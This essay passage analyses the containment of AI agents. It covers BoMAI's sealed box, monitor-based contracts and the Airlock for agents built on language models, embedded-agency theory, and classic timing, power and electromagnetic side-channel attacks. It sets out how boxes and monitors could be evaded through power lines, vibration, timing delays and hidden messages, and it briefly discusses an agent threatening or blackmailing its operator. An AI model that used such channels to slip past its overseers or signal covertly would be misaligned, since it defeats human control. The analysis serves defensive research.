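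The theorem also does not establish when the benign episodes begin. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent should learn very early that opening the door ends its rewards. It never sees the outside world directly, and it should learn this well before it knows enough to make elaborate plans there. This seems plausible for an agent that starts out ignorant, but the argument would not apply to one that had already been trained on most of the internet.

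The evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption is thin, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. They looked at ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard and found the smallest neural network that performed above the median on each. The widest layer had 8 units for a task with three state variables, and 400 and 1,600 units for two tasks with 24 state variables. Larger environments tended to need larger networks. But the assumption compares a room with the same room plus its surroundings, and none of these tasks contained another. Cohen and colleagues say the exercise shows that the assumption can be tested, and that the next step is comparing nested environments.

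### The box

The graph has no arrow from the room to the outside world during an episode, which is justified only if someone builds a room that prevents such influence. The appendix to both papers describes a design for this room as within the budget of a nation or a large company.

The operator sits in a glass box surrounded, in order, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage around it (a conducting enclosure that blocks radio waves). The computer is in the inner wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen through the glass but cannot take the machine apart. The operator enters observations and rewards by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass, and ends the episode by blocking another beam.

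Pressure sensors monitor both near-vacuums. If the pressure rises in either one, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure, with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues say this occupational hazard is much smaller than a coal miner's or an astronaut's. When the operator ends an episode properly, the system disarms the explosives, fills the near-vacuums with air and unlocks the doors.

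The argument that the box is sealed starts from a list of the ways in which information can cross space:

- matter waves, by which the authors mean sound and other vibrations;
- packets of matter;
- light, including radio and other electromagnetic radiation;
- gravitational waves.

They also assume that the operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only a human body and clothes, and cannot control the emission of any particles with mass that pass through glass. From this they argue that a builder can keep the operator from sending more than X bits to the outside during an episode.

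Most of the work goes into containing vibration. Unless the box is in orbit, at least one solid support has to cross the near-vacuums, and the operator could send signals through it by tapping on the floor. The operator's limited energy caps the frequencies they can produce, and very low frequencies carry too little information within the time limit, so only a finite band needs to be dealt with. The part of the support next to the glass weakens vibrations in this band, for instance by detecting a wave and producing an opposite one further along. The part next to the inner concrete box then adds enough random vibration to mask what remains.

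Shannon's formula gives the capacity of a noisy channel of limited bandwidth as W log₂(1 + S/N) bits a second, where W is the bandwidth in hertz and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. If the bandwidth is 10,000 hertz, the episode lasts an hour, and the noise is a million times as powerful as the signal, about 52 bits can still get out. To reduce X to one bit, the noise would have to be about 52 million times as powerful as the signal.

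The cage blocks radio waves, and any matter that broke through the glass would set off the explosives. In principle the operator could signal by moving around and blocking neutrinos, subatomic particles that pass through almost everything, but a typical person stops only one every few years. Muons are easier to block, but a layer of lead could deal with them. Gravitational waves from a person's movements are far too weak to detect. Cohen and colleagues call these possibilities distractions from the problem of vibration.

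### What the bound leaves out

The main text says that no information can leave the room while the door is closed, so the graph has no arrow there. The appendix argues only that at most X bits can leave. The builder chooses X and can make it small, but the argument does not show that it can be zero. The construction therefore limits the leak but does not provide the sealed graph that the theorem assumes.

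The limit also covers only the operator, not the computer. The appendix concludes that the box is opaque "with respect to information about the operator's behavior", and its main steps depend on the fact that a human body cannot generate much energy or very high frequencies. A computer, however, draws power continuously and switches its circuits billions of times a second. In the calculation above, widening the band from 10,000 hertz to a billion at the same signal-to-noise ratio would raise the hourly total from 52 bits to about 5.2 million.

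The computer's position makes this worse. The treated support has its damping next to the glass and its noise source next to the inner concrete box. Both are between the operator and the wall that holds the computer. Vibrations from a fan or a power converter in that wall begin on the far side of the barrier, with only the outer near-vacuum, the outer concrete and whatever holds up the inner box still ahead of them. The computer's radio emissions do meet the Faraday cage. But the cage has to work at the computer's frequencies, and a cable through the cage could carry a signal past it. (How well real enclosures perform is a matter for measurement.)

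Neither paper mentions a power supply or cooling. The computer runs "disconnected from the outside world", which most naturally refers to networks. If the machine runs on mains electricity, its changing load can be measured on the supply line, which passes through every layer of the box. If a fan or water pipe removes its heat, the box has another opening.

A builder could probably fix this for a small computer. Batteries inside the wall would replace the cable, and the concrete could absorb the heat until the episode ended. A one-kilowatt computer would warm twenty tonnes of concrete by about 0.2°C an hour, so an episode could last all day, but a 100-kilowatt computer would warm it by about 20°C an hour. The design as written does not include these measures, and a machine powerful enough to need the box might produce too much heat for them to work.

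Even the explosives are an output, because an observer who sees the structure blow up learns that something raised the pressure, and when. If the observer notes the time to the nearest second in a one-hour episode, the timing alone can carry nearly 12 bits.

### A useful leak needs a return path

There is good reason to think that BoMAI wouldn't exploit a leak, because it values only the reward it receives in the current episode. If its processor broadcast a message to the whole city, that would be worth nothing to the agent unless the response raised its reward before the episode ended. A useful leak therefore requires an unmodelled output, something outside that responds to it, and an unmodelled input through which the response affects the reward, all within the episode. The exploding box could not raise the reward this way, because the explosion ends the episode and destroys the agent.

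The episodes also make it harder to prepare someone to respond to a signal. One bit would be enough to trigger an accomplice who already knew what to do. An agent with long-term goals could recruit the accomplice through the operator in one episode and send the signal in the next. BoMAI has no reason to recruit one, because the benefit would come in a later episode, and its objective counts only reward from the current episode.

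This reply answers the objection about the missing arrow quite well. An outward leak on its own adds an arrow to the graph but no path back to the reward, so the true environment is still benign and the theorem's reasoning still holds. The designers' claim that no information leaves the room is stronger than their theorem requires.

The components to worry about are therefore those that carry signals both into and out of the agent, such as a power cable. The agent's calculations change the load on the line, which somebody outside can measure. That person can also lower the voltage, which may make the processor store the wrong number. If the agent's calculations happened to produce a pattern that led to higher stored rewards, the agent would learn the connection as it would any other regularity.

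A return path like this would make the theorem's main assumption, the Space Requirements Assumption, false. This assumption is that every accurate model that is not benign uses more space than the true model. With the return path, the real reward would depend on outside events that depended on the agent's actions, so on a natural reading of the definition of "benign", an accurate model of the true environment would not be benign. That includes the true model, which cannot use more space than itself.

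An input channel without an output channel gives the agent nothing to gain outside the room, but it weakens the case for the assumption. If the room's supply voltage follows the city's demand for electricity and this affects the observations, an accurate model has to keep track of some of the outside world during the episode. It then needs less extra memory to represent the agent's influence on the outside world too. The penalty therefore separates harmless models from harmful ones most clearly when nothing gets in, but the appendix covers only what gets out. The order of the parts in the support also suits outward signals. An incoming vibration is still at full strength when the noise is added, and the damping then weakens the signal and the noise together.

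The phrase "before the episode ends" should refer to the moment when the quantity the agent is maximising becomes fixed, which locking the door does not determine. In the memory-cell plan, the return path is the operator walking out of the door and somebody later altering the computer. This all happens after the episode has physically ended, but it still counts as a return path in a model that takes the reward to be the stored number, because that number can still change.

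Cohen and colleagues deal with physical interference by assuming that nobody has tampered with the computer, an assumption they say underlies all results in computer science. BoMAI depends heavily on it. If interference changed a stored reward even once, and the agent learned from the stored value, the data would begin to favour the memory-cell model over the harmless one. A fault could therefore change what the agent believes it is maximising, in addition to causing the wrong answers it might cause in an ordinary program.

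The reply also addresses only the agent's incentives, not other people's. A competitor with an antenna could learn what the operator and BoMAI were discussing, even if BoMAI gained nothing from being overheard. An agent that is indifferent to the outside world may also still endanger it. In discussing whether BoMAI might blackmail its operator, Cohen and colleagues note that it would have no incentive to disable a threat to the outside world after making one. They do not consider this extremely dangerous, because the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. An unmodelled output would remove that protection by letting the agent carry out the threat without the operator.

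### Two frameworks for software agents

BoMAI is a theoretical construction, but two formal frameworks from 2026 are meant for agents built on language models, which already browse websites, run programs and make payments. Both frameworks put a checker between the agent and its tools, without shaping the agent's goals. Their theorems hold even if an attacker has taken over the agent, so they don't require an assumption like BoMAI's myopia, but they do require assumptions about the interface.

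*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) considers agents that test computer systems for weaknesses. A contract states which targets the agent may touch, which kinds of effect it may have, how much of its resources it may use and where it may send its findings. In the paper's example, an agent may make up to 10,000 web requests to one company's sites, using only GET and HEAD. A monitor checks each proposed effect and blocks it if it would break the contract. The paper proves that the effects the monitor allows always satisfy the contract.

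This result depends on what David and colleagues call the Effect Observability Assumption. It models the system's entire external interface as three classes of event, network requests, file operations and program executions. Every real effect must correspond to an event in one of these classes, and the monitor must see each event before it takes effect. For the theorem to apply to an actual system, each event must also be described correctly, the monitor's refusals must stop the effect, and the events must declare every data flow the contract is supposed to control. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem, but David and colleagues leave these conditions to whoever deploys the system.

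Physical channels can fall outside the theorem in two ways. If a tool gains raw access to the hardware and sends a network packet that the monitor does not detect, the assumption is false and the theorem does not apply. If the agent's calculations make the processor hum, the hum is not an event in any of the three classes, so an observer can learn something from it even while the monitor enforces the contract perfectly.

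David and colleagues put timing channels out of scope. Each event carries a timestamp, but the core contract has no rules about time. In their example, the agent could pause briefly or for longer before each of its 10,000 requests. Every request would be permitted, and whoever ran the target site could read up to 10,000 bits from the pauses, enough for 39 keys of 256 bits. To prevent this, the system would have to even out the timing, or the contract language would have to be extended with rules about delays. Messages hidden in the content of permitted requests are also out of scope, because the model does not record that content.

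In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) require the agent to supply a proof with every tool call. A program called the Airlock checks that the call will preserve the agreed conditions, such as a spending limit, and runs it only if the proof is correct. The guarantee covers every possible agent, provided that several assumptions hold, including isolation.

Isolation means that the agent acts on the system only through the calls that the Airlock runs. Nothing else the agent does, "through any channel", may change the world, the contract's record of it or the internal state of a running tool. Each tool receives only the input fixed at the start of the call, and what happens during the call must not depend on the agent's computation. This comes close to stating the assumption, usually implicit in the agent-environment loop, that computing has no physical effects of its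 own.

The assumption allows Ciliberto and colleagues to study each tool with the agent switched off. They compare a real run with a *reference execution*, in which none of the agent's processes are active but outside services and time continue as usual. Under isolation, any state that a tool can reach with an agent present is also reachable in some reference execution. Engineers can therefore analyse the tools once and apply the results to every agent. The proof uses noninterference methods.

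Without isolation, the argument can fail at several points. For example, if the agent can make payments directly, the Airlock's records may show an intact budget when the money has been spent. A proof that the recorded spending stays within budget then doesn't show that the actual spending does. The designers could enlarge their model of each tool to include everything the agent might do outside the interface. But if that includes breaking the contract, no call can pass the check, and the system is safe only because it prevents the agent from doing anything useful.

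Ciliberto and colleagues note that isolation is sufficient for their guarantee but not necessary. An agent may keep some direct access if the models cover every possible effect of that access and those effects preserve the required conditions. The same would apply to a physical channel that somebody had identified and measured.

The usual way to isolate the agent, they suggest, is to run it in a container or a lightweight virtual machine with no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials. This blocks the channels that software manages, but if the agent and the tools share a processor, a heavy calculation by the agent may still slow a tool down. The guarantee can still hold if the tool might have been equally slow in a reference execution, because the agent has then not made any new state possible. But the agent may have chosen which of the possible delays occurred, and somebody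 timing the tool could read a message from that choice.

The sandbox may also permit one network route, to the company that runs the agent's language model. If the agent sends its observations there, the company receives them even though the Airlock has checked every tool call. Ciliberto and colleagues say the parties must decide whether the company is an intended recipient. If it isn't, they can run the model on a machine under their own access controls, or use confidential computing, which uses hardware protections meant to keep the machine's operator from reading the data.

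## Models that place the agent inside the physical world

The theorems about BoMAI and the Airlock assume that the agent stays separate from the world. Theorists have also tried treating the agent as part of a single physical world. Power draw, heat and noise are then ordinary events in the model, so modellers don't have to add them as extra arrows.

### An environment that computes the agent

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) presents one of the most radical of these models. Orseau and Ring's practical concern was that an agent may behave very riskily if it doesn't recognise that something outside it might alter its computer or memory. They moved the agent into the environment in two stages.

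In *space embedding*, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment, which can read and rewrite both. An imaginary outside device still does the agent's calculations instantly. At each step, the agent proposes a new version of its own code, and the environment determines the actual next version. The model doesn't need separate actions and observations, because any information can pass through the agent's memory.

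In the usual loop, two agents that always take the same actions earn the same rewards, even if they work differently inside, but an environment with access to their code can treat them differently. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent 1, so no agent can match all the others in every environment. The printing program has a milder version of this problem. If it did its extra arithmetic on every bit of the key instead of only on the 1s, the printout would be the same, but a neighbour with a power meter could tell the two versions apart.

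*Space-time embedding* removes the outside device, so the environment also does the agent's calculations and thereby determines how much computing the agent gets. The resulting equation is easiest to read beside AIXI's, written in the same recursive form:

AIXI: V(h) = max (over a) Σ (over o, r) ξ(o, r | h, a) × [r + V(haor)]

Orseau and Ring: V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ (over πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

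In AIXI's equation, h is the history so far, and ξ is the probability that AIXI's mixture of programs assigns to the next observation and reward. In the other equation, πₜ is the entire content of the agent's part of the world at step t, including its code and memory. ρ is the probability that the environment turns one state into the next. The utility u scores each sequence of states from 0 to 1, and γₜ is the weight given to step t. The best agent is the initial program π₁ of at most l bits that has the highest V(π₁).

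AIXI's equation takes a maximum at every step because the agent keeps choosing from outside the world. Orseau and Ring maximise only once, over initial programs, and every later step is a sum over what the environment might do. They conclude that only the programmers who write the initial program, π₁, exercise genuine choice, but add that the programmers are also part of the environment.

In Hutter's model, the agent and the environment are two Turing machines, and neither can read the other's work tapes. Orseau and Ring use one machine, in which the agent's tape is one of the environment's working tapes. They also describe an agent living in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its score depends on keeping a certain pattern, its "heart", intact. Small moving patterns called gliders can drift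 in and destroy the heart without reaching the agent as observations. The agent also affects its surroundings along the whole edge of the square, and after a few steps it may no longer be clear where that edge is.

Orseau and Ring state that any computation an embedded agent performs necessarily affects its environment. This contradicts the assumption in the agent-environment loop that computing an action has no physical effects.

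The difficulty is choosing ρ. If ρ is a universal mixture that gives some weight to every computable world, it includes worlds where the observer's record depends on the processor load and worlds where it doesn't, so nothing follows about a particular machine. If ρ instead describes one machine in one room, somebody has to write that description, and ρ will lack the power line if they forget it. Orseau and Ring, who use ρ to mean the universe we live in, acknowledge that "we greatly lack insight into ρ".

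Wyeth and Hutter think the model may capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Their doubt seems justified for containment, because the equation can represent a leak through the power supply but doesn't help an engineer find one.

### Where the agent ends

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare Alexei, who plays a video game from outside it and is usually likened to AIXI, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. They argue that agents like Emmy have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

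"Embedded Agency" gives a reason for doubting the channels that has little to do with heat or noise: an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, they will make the same choice. Whether Emmy, the paper's example of an embedded agent, controls one robot or both depends on where she draws the boundary around herself. No signal passes between the robots, so no shielding could block the connection. Similarly, someone who can run an exact copy of an agent on the same inputs can learn its answers without measuring anything.

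Demski and Garrabrant also criticise Orseau and Ring's approach for defining an agent's intelligence from the viewpoint of a superintelligent designer who selects the agent from outside the universe. But they concede that people who write down decision problems do something similar, because anyone considering which agent to put into a problem has already divided the world into an agent-shaped hole and everything else.

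Cartesian frames make that division an explicit choice. In the definition that Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, use, a frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible states of the environment, and a rule that gives the resulting world for each pair. One can write it as a table. Here is part of a frame for the printing program, if it could choose its own processor load:

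| | Meter reads correctly | Noise flips the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Print 1, light load | 1, low reading | 1, high reading |
| Print 1, heavy load | 1, high reading | 1, low reading |

A modeller can use a coarser description of the world, such as one that records the printed symbol and ignores the meter. Every entry above then becomes "1", and the two rows are identical. Garrabrant and colleagues usually delete duplicate rows, since options that always lead to the same outcomes are in effect the same act. This is reasonable for many decision problems, but it leaves out covert channels, in which the sender signals by choosing between options that the coarse description treats as the same.

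Scott Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020) derives versions of outputs and inputs from such tables instead of assuming them. An agent *controls* a fact if it has one option that guarantees the fact is true and another that guarantees it is false, whatever the environment does. If the meter always reads correctly, the printing program controls whether the reading is high. With the noise column included, it doesn't, because neither option guarantees either reading. The frame contains no probabilities, so this test treats a meter that is wrong once in a million readings the same as a useless one, and Shannon's capacity formula is the better tool for noisy leaks.

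An agent *observes* a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that matches one when the fact is true and the other when it is false. Garrabrant proves that, if the environment has at least one possible state, an agent cannot both observe and control the same fact. Similarly, the agent cannot observe, in this sense, whether the thermometer in the sealed case reads above 30°C if, in some state of the environment, hard calculations can push the reading above 30°C while easy ones leave it below. A modeller can therefore use the theory to identify a sensor that the agent's own computing disturbs, provided the modelled worlds include the reading and the heat that affects it.

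### Universal agents since 2025

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls AIXI the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence, and still describes it as an agent that issues actions and receives observations and rewards. Several recent theories revise that description, though "embedded" does not mean the same thing in all of them.

The main change in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) is that the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Each of its hypotheses is a whole universe that generates both. This helps when the agent interacts with copies of itself. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical agents each decide whether to cooperate, and each would gain by defecting if the other's choice were fixed. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's, so it can justify cooperating. Meulemans and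 colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior, which favours universes with short programs, always links beliefs about the agent to beliefs about its environment. This is roughly because a universe is shorter to describe if its inhabitants share code.

The histories in this theory still consist of listed actions and perceptions. If a neighbour reads the agent's power meter and responds in a way the agent perceives, some universe in the theory can represent the whole sequence. If the neighbour just writes the reading in a notebook, the history is the same as if there had been no leak.

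Predicting actions and perceptions together can also prevent an agent's predictor from learning a very simple rule. Wyeth and Hutter showed this for a version of AIXI that makes these joint predictions with the standard universal distribution. When the environment returns each action as the next perception, the predictor fails to learn this rule for some sequences of actions. Those sequences are uncomputable, and the agent might never produce them. Rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to one solves the problem for deterministic environments.

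*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves a broader guarantee. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, and it may answer at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. A predictor with this device can learn a rule that covers only part of its data, even if the rest follows no computable pattern. For example, it can learn that every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. This is encouraging for agents in worlds they can only partly model. However, the guarantee covers only predictions of the bits in the data, so it does not cover physical effects that never change those bits.

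Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, come closest to a condition that an engineer could use. Their agent is a finite patch of a world such as Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbours. The boundary of the cells that hold the agent's internal state is the set of other cells that can affect them within a given number of steps. They prove that if this boundary coincides with the agent's input cells, the agent is equivalent to an ordinary one that receives observations and takes actions in a partly observed environment.

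The condition makes precise one part of the loop's assumption about observations, that nothing may reach the internal state except through the inputs. It does not similarly restrict what leaves the agent. Neighbouring cells in the Game of Life affect each other, so the cells just outside the agent can change in response to the cells just inside, and somebody watching the outside cells could learn about the agent's internal state.

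These theories can therefore express many of the missing channels, and sometimes define exactly what their absence would mean. But they cannot prove that a given computer lacks these channels, because a proof would require a description of the computer's physics that included every path in and out. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could complete even a shorter list of such paths.

### Why leaking in is harder than leaking out

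An engineer may be able to close the unmodelled input channels without listing them all. The AI researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) argues in *Side-channels* (2022) that computers inevitably leak information outward, but a carefully run program can learn nothing about the outside world beyond what its inputs reveal.

An outsider who wants to learn about a computation can use any instrument, such as an accurate clock, a sensitive microphone or a magnetic field sensor. Distance reduces what the outsider can learn but doesn't eliminate it. For example, anyone who receives an output, however far away, can also measure when it arrives.

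A program cannot measure its surroundings on its own. When a computer correctly runs a deterministic function f on an input x, the first value it calculates depends only on f and x. Each later value depends only on f, x and the values before it, so it too depends only on f and x. If the same computation runs in a hot room in Lagos and a cold room in Oslo, all its values are identical, so the program cannot find out which room it is in. This is noninterference with the roles reversed, where the outside world is High and the program is Low.

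Davidad suggests that the program could infer at most that whoever is running it has a certain amount of computing power. Even that is uncertain, because an optimizing compiler might have skipped some of the work.

Correct deterministic execution is thus one way for a machine to meet Lewandowski and colleagues' condition. It would also close one of BoMAI's possible return paths, because changes in the supply voltage cannot carry an outside response into the calculation if they never cause an error. The operator's typed observations could still carry one in.

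The argument limits what a program can discover, but it does not show that the program is safe from outsiders. davidad notes that someone with physical access can open the computer and attach electrodes to the memory wiring. The machine then no longer computes f correctly. The argument also does not cover someone who tampers with a sensor, because the false reading arrives as part of x.

### Rounding errors, memory faults and improvised clocks

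One commenter on *Side-channels* objected that even deterministic code can reveal the hardware it runs on. Computers store most fractions and very large numbers approximately, so the order of addition can affect the answer. In the common 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ twice gives 10¹⁶, because the format can't represent 10¹⁶ + 1 and rounds it down each time. Adding the two 1s together first gives 10¹⁶ + 2. If eight processor cores each add up an eighth of a list, the rounding errors may show that there were eight parts. A program with enough information about its processor might be able to guess where to attack it.

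davidad replied that binary arithmetic is so natural that alien computers would probably use it too, and that it therefore reveals little about ours. He would filter out the details of the number format that vary between manufacturers. The commenter answered that every small design decision reveals a few more bits and that these add up.

Both points are compatible with the original argument if "inputs" includes the definition of f. A fixed number format and a fixed order of addition are part of that definition, so the program can learn about them but not about the particular room. But if the number of cores varies with how busy the machine is, the rounding errors carry new information about other people's work, and the computer is not running a single deterministic function.

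Another objection was that no hardware is perfect, since cosmic rays and heat can flip bits in memory. Citing a US government study, davidad gave a rate of 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters, and estimated that training the language model GPT-3 took 1 to 3 million device-hours. Multiplying these gives 0.0002 to 0.06 expected faults, so the chance of at least one fault during training would be between about 0.02% and 6%.

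This calculation assumes that "device" means the same thing in both figures. If the fault rate is per memory chip and each processor used 40 chips, the expected number of faults would be between 0.008 and 2.4. It also grows in proportion to the size of the training run. But davidad's reply doesn't depend entirely on faults being rare. A few flipped bits would be almost random, and he saw no way for an algorithm to extract facts about life on Earth from cosmic rays. This is convincing for a subject like virology, but less so for local facts such as room temperature, since heat makes some errors more likely.

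The hardest objection concerns programs that look for errors. The commenter v redex raised Spectre, a family of attacks in which a sandboxed program infers data it has no permission to read, often by timing its own memory accesses. In reply, davidad said that such attacks need a clock or some other source of nondeterminism, such as memory shared between running programs. He was confident that the attack would be impossible without any such source.

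A commenter also suggested that a program could build its own clock with Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in one row of memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows. Whether a bit flips depends partly on how fast the accesses come. A program could insert an instruction between accesses and count how many it took to flip a bit, to estimate how long the instruction took. The commenter was not sure this attack would work, but argued that nobody had ruled out something like it.

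The same comment called davidad's argument a bit circular, because preventing all nondeterminism obviously prevents a program from learning through it. The argument is close to a tautology, but it is useful because it replaces a list of every possible inward channel with one requirement, that the hardware execute the program correctly. The disagreement is about whether hardware meets that requirement when a program is trying to make it fail. Fault rates from ordinary workloads don't answer this, because ordinary programs aren't trying to flip bits.

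### What the argument requires in practice

A correctly executed program has access only to its inputs, so its training data determine what it can learn. *Side-channels* holds that the data should be about as likely in our universe as in one where octopus-like minds made of organosilicon built the AI and atoms worked differently. Games of Go that a system plays against itself pass this test. A simulator of randomly shaped solid objects obeying Newton's laws reveals somewhat more about our world but has more engineering uses. Huge collections of web pages such as CommonCrawl fail the test badly.

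The argument therefore applies to narrow systems but offers little reassurance about a language model, which can learn about virology from its training data without a side channel. An agent that browses the web also constantly receives new inputs. If it can detect which of two replies arrived first, their order is another input, which it can use as a crude clock.

The program must also have no access to a clock, a network or a physical source of randomness, and the computer should use error-correcting memory. A pseudorandom generator is acceptable if it starts from a fixed number, because that number is just another input. One precedent for running software this way is smart contracts, which are programs that many computers on a blockchain run separately. They have to be deterministic so that all the computers agree on the result.

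Training a large model is harder to make deterministic because thousands of processors work at once. According to v redex, practical AI needs so much parallelism that it probably can't be deterministic. In a method called HOGWILD, for example, processors update shared numbers without waiting for one another, so the result depends on which one finishes first. Temperature, other jobs or a slow cable can affect that order. A deterministic system fixes the order of the updates in advance, so some processors sit idle while others catch up.

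In 2022, davidad replied that large-scale training had already moved away from such methods because deterministic ones made communication between processors easier to optimise. He believed a laboratory could make its graphics processors fully deterministic with no noticeable loss of speed. He said this was unusual and would not happen by default or through ordinary sandboxing software.

A server that runs a trained model for many users may process several requests together in a batch. If the size of the batch changes the order in which the processor adds numbers, one user's traffic can change the rounding errors in the computation of another user's answer, and occasionally change a word of that answer. The first user's traffic is then an unmodelled input, like the heavy job that made the printing program run out of time. Engineers can remove this input by having the processor add the numbers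 in the same order for every batch size.

They can also test for determinism more easily than for outward leaks, because they don't have to guess which instrument an observer might use. They run the same program on two machines, under different loads and temperatures, and compare every bit. A mismatch proves that something other than the listed inputs affected the calculation, while a match is weaker evidence because it covers only the programs and conditions they tested.

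## Experiments on what power, timing, radiation and sound reveal

Since the 1980s, researchers have used clocks, resistors, antennas and microphones to test computers for outward leaks. Most of their targets hold cryptographic keys, which make good test cases because a recovered key is easy to check.

### Running time

A program's running time depends on its data because programmers skip work that isn't needed, processors fetch recently used data faster than other data, and on some chips a multiplication takes longer for some numbers than for others. In *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, Kocher (1996) argued that the total time of a long cryptographic calculation can reveal the whole key, not just how many of its bits are 1s.

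In Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a computer raises a known number y to a secret power x and keeps the remainder after dividing by another number. A simple program works through x one bit at a time. It squares its running result at every step and also multiplies by y if the bit is 1, much as the printing program does extra arithmetic on 1s. The observer can measure only the total time of each calculation, but can do so for many values of y.

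Suppose the observer has guessed the first few bits of x. For each y, they can work out how long those steps should have taken and subtract this from the total. A right guess removes a real source of variation, so the remaining times are more alike. A wrong guess subtracts unrelated numbers, which spreads the times out. If the calculation has w steps, and the observer has predicted c of them correctly and d wrongly, the variance of the remaining times is about

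Var(e) + (w − c + d) × Var(t),

where Var(t) is the variance of one step's time and Var(e) is the variance from measurement error. The observer keeps the guess with the smaller variance and moves on to the next bit. Mistakes are easy to notice, because after one of them no further guess reduces the variance.

Kocher tried this on a 120 MHz Pentium PC running a cryptographic library with a 256-bit secret exponent. One multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds, with a standard deviation of only 12. Even so, 250 timings were enough to distinguish the right guess from a wrong one in 88.5% of 2,450 comparisons. This tested the central step of the attack under good conditions, since Kocher knew the software, had accurate timings and did not have to recover a key from a stranger's machine.

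Kocher pointed out that doing the extra multiplication at every step, and discarding the result when the bit is 0, doesn't make the running time constant, because the number the program keeps still affects how long the next squaring takes. A better defence is *blinding*, in which the computer multiplies the input by a secret random number beforehand and corrects the answer afterwards, so the observer can't predict how long any step should take.

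### Power

The power a chip uses depends on the data it processes, because current flows whenever charge moves onto or off the gate of one of its transistors. To measure the current, an observer puts a small resistor in the supply line and records the voltage across it. The series of readings from one operation is called a *trace*.

Kocher, Jaffe and Jun (1999), in *Differential Power Analysis*, recorded the power use of smart cards running DES, an older US encryption standard. A single recording clearly showed the cipher's 16 rounds. It could also show which branch a program had taken, directly revealing key bits if the choice of branch depended on them.

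The effect of a single bit of data is usually too small to see in one trace, so Kocher and colleagues used averages. In DES, some internal bits depend on the message and just six bits of the key. The observer guesses those six bits, predicts one internal bit for each encryption, and sorts the traces into two piles by that prediction. The observer then subtracts one pile's average from the other's. The difference spikes at the moments when the chip handles that bit if the guess is right, but shrinks towards zero if the guess is wrong, because the piles are then effectively random. Each group of six key bits has only 64 possible values to try.

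With 1,000 traces, a correct guess produced clearly visible spikes. A more detailed measurement with 10,000 traces showed that one bit changed the current by about 40 microamps, several times less than the normal variation at that moment. Kocher and colleagues reported using this method to extract keys from almost 50 products, and suitable recording equipment cost less than $400. The observer needed electrical contact with the device, which is easy to get with a smart card because its user carries it around.

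### A law for weak signals

These attacks share a simple model of leakage:

trace = f(data) + noise.

The function f describes how the physical quantity depends on the data. One common choice is the *Hamming weight*, the number of 1s in a value, which is 3 for 10110. Another is the *Hamming distance*, the number of bits that change when one value replaces another. Replacing 10110 with 10011 changes two bits. The Hamming distance is often more realistic for power, because charge moves when a bit changes.

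To test a guess about the secret, an observer uses f to predict the leakage for each measurement and calculates the correlation between the predictions and the readings. Call the true correlation for the right guess ρ. A wrong guess has a true correlation near zero, but over N measurements it will typically appear to have one of about 1/√N by chance. The right guess stands out if ρ is several times larger than this. If the observer requires it to be five times larger, then

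N = 25/ρ².

A correlation ρ of 0.1 takes 2,500 measurements, and a correlation of 0.01 takes 250,000. When the noise is much larger than the signal, ρ is roughly the size of the signal divided by the size of the noise, so a signal ten times weaker takes about a hundred times as many measurements. The capacity of the printing program's bad power meter followed the same square law.

Adding noise has the same effect as weakening the signal. In Kocher's example, an attacker can break a system whose timings vary by 10 milliseconds after measuring 1,000 of them. Adding a random delay with a standard deviation of one second makes the variation 100 times as large, and the attacker then needs about 10,000 times as many timings, or 10 million. That is probably more than most attackers could gather, but it is a small safety margin by cryptographic standards. The delay also makes the system very slow,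 since it has to average several seconds.

The law assumes that the secret stays the same while the observer collects measurements. A device that changes its key after every few uses limits N, no matter how long the observer keeps measuring. Kocher and colleagues recommended this design because shielding and noise generally can't reduce the signal to zero. Heavy shielding can still make an attack infeasible, but it makes the device more expensive and larger.

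### Radiation from a screen

A changing current produces radio waves as well as a changing load on the power supply. Digital circuits switch abruptly between voltages, which gives their signals many high-frequency components. These components are weaker than the low-frequency ones, but circuits radiate them more efficiently, so the emissions can stay about equally strong up to several hundred megahertz.

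Van Eck (1985), in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units*, studied the cathode-ray screens that computers then used. These screens amplify the video signal to several hundred volts, so it usually dominates the radiation they emit. The signal also resembles a television broadcast, so Van Eck could read the text on a screen with an ordinary television from about 50 metres away, or from about 10 metres if the display had a metal case. The television could not keep the picture steady on its own, but adding a circuit that cost about $15 could fix this.

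A screen is easy to eavesdrop on because it redraws the same picture dozens of times a second, and each redraw gives the eavesdropper another measurement. Placing many terminals in one room didn't hide any of them, because even two units of the same model radiated most strongly at different frequencies.

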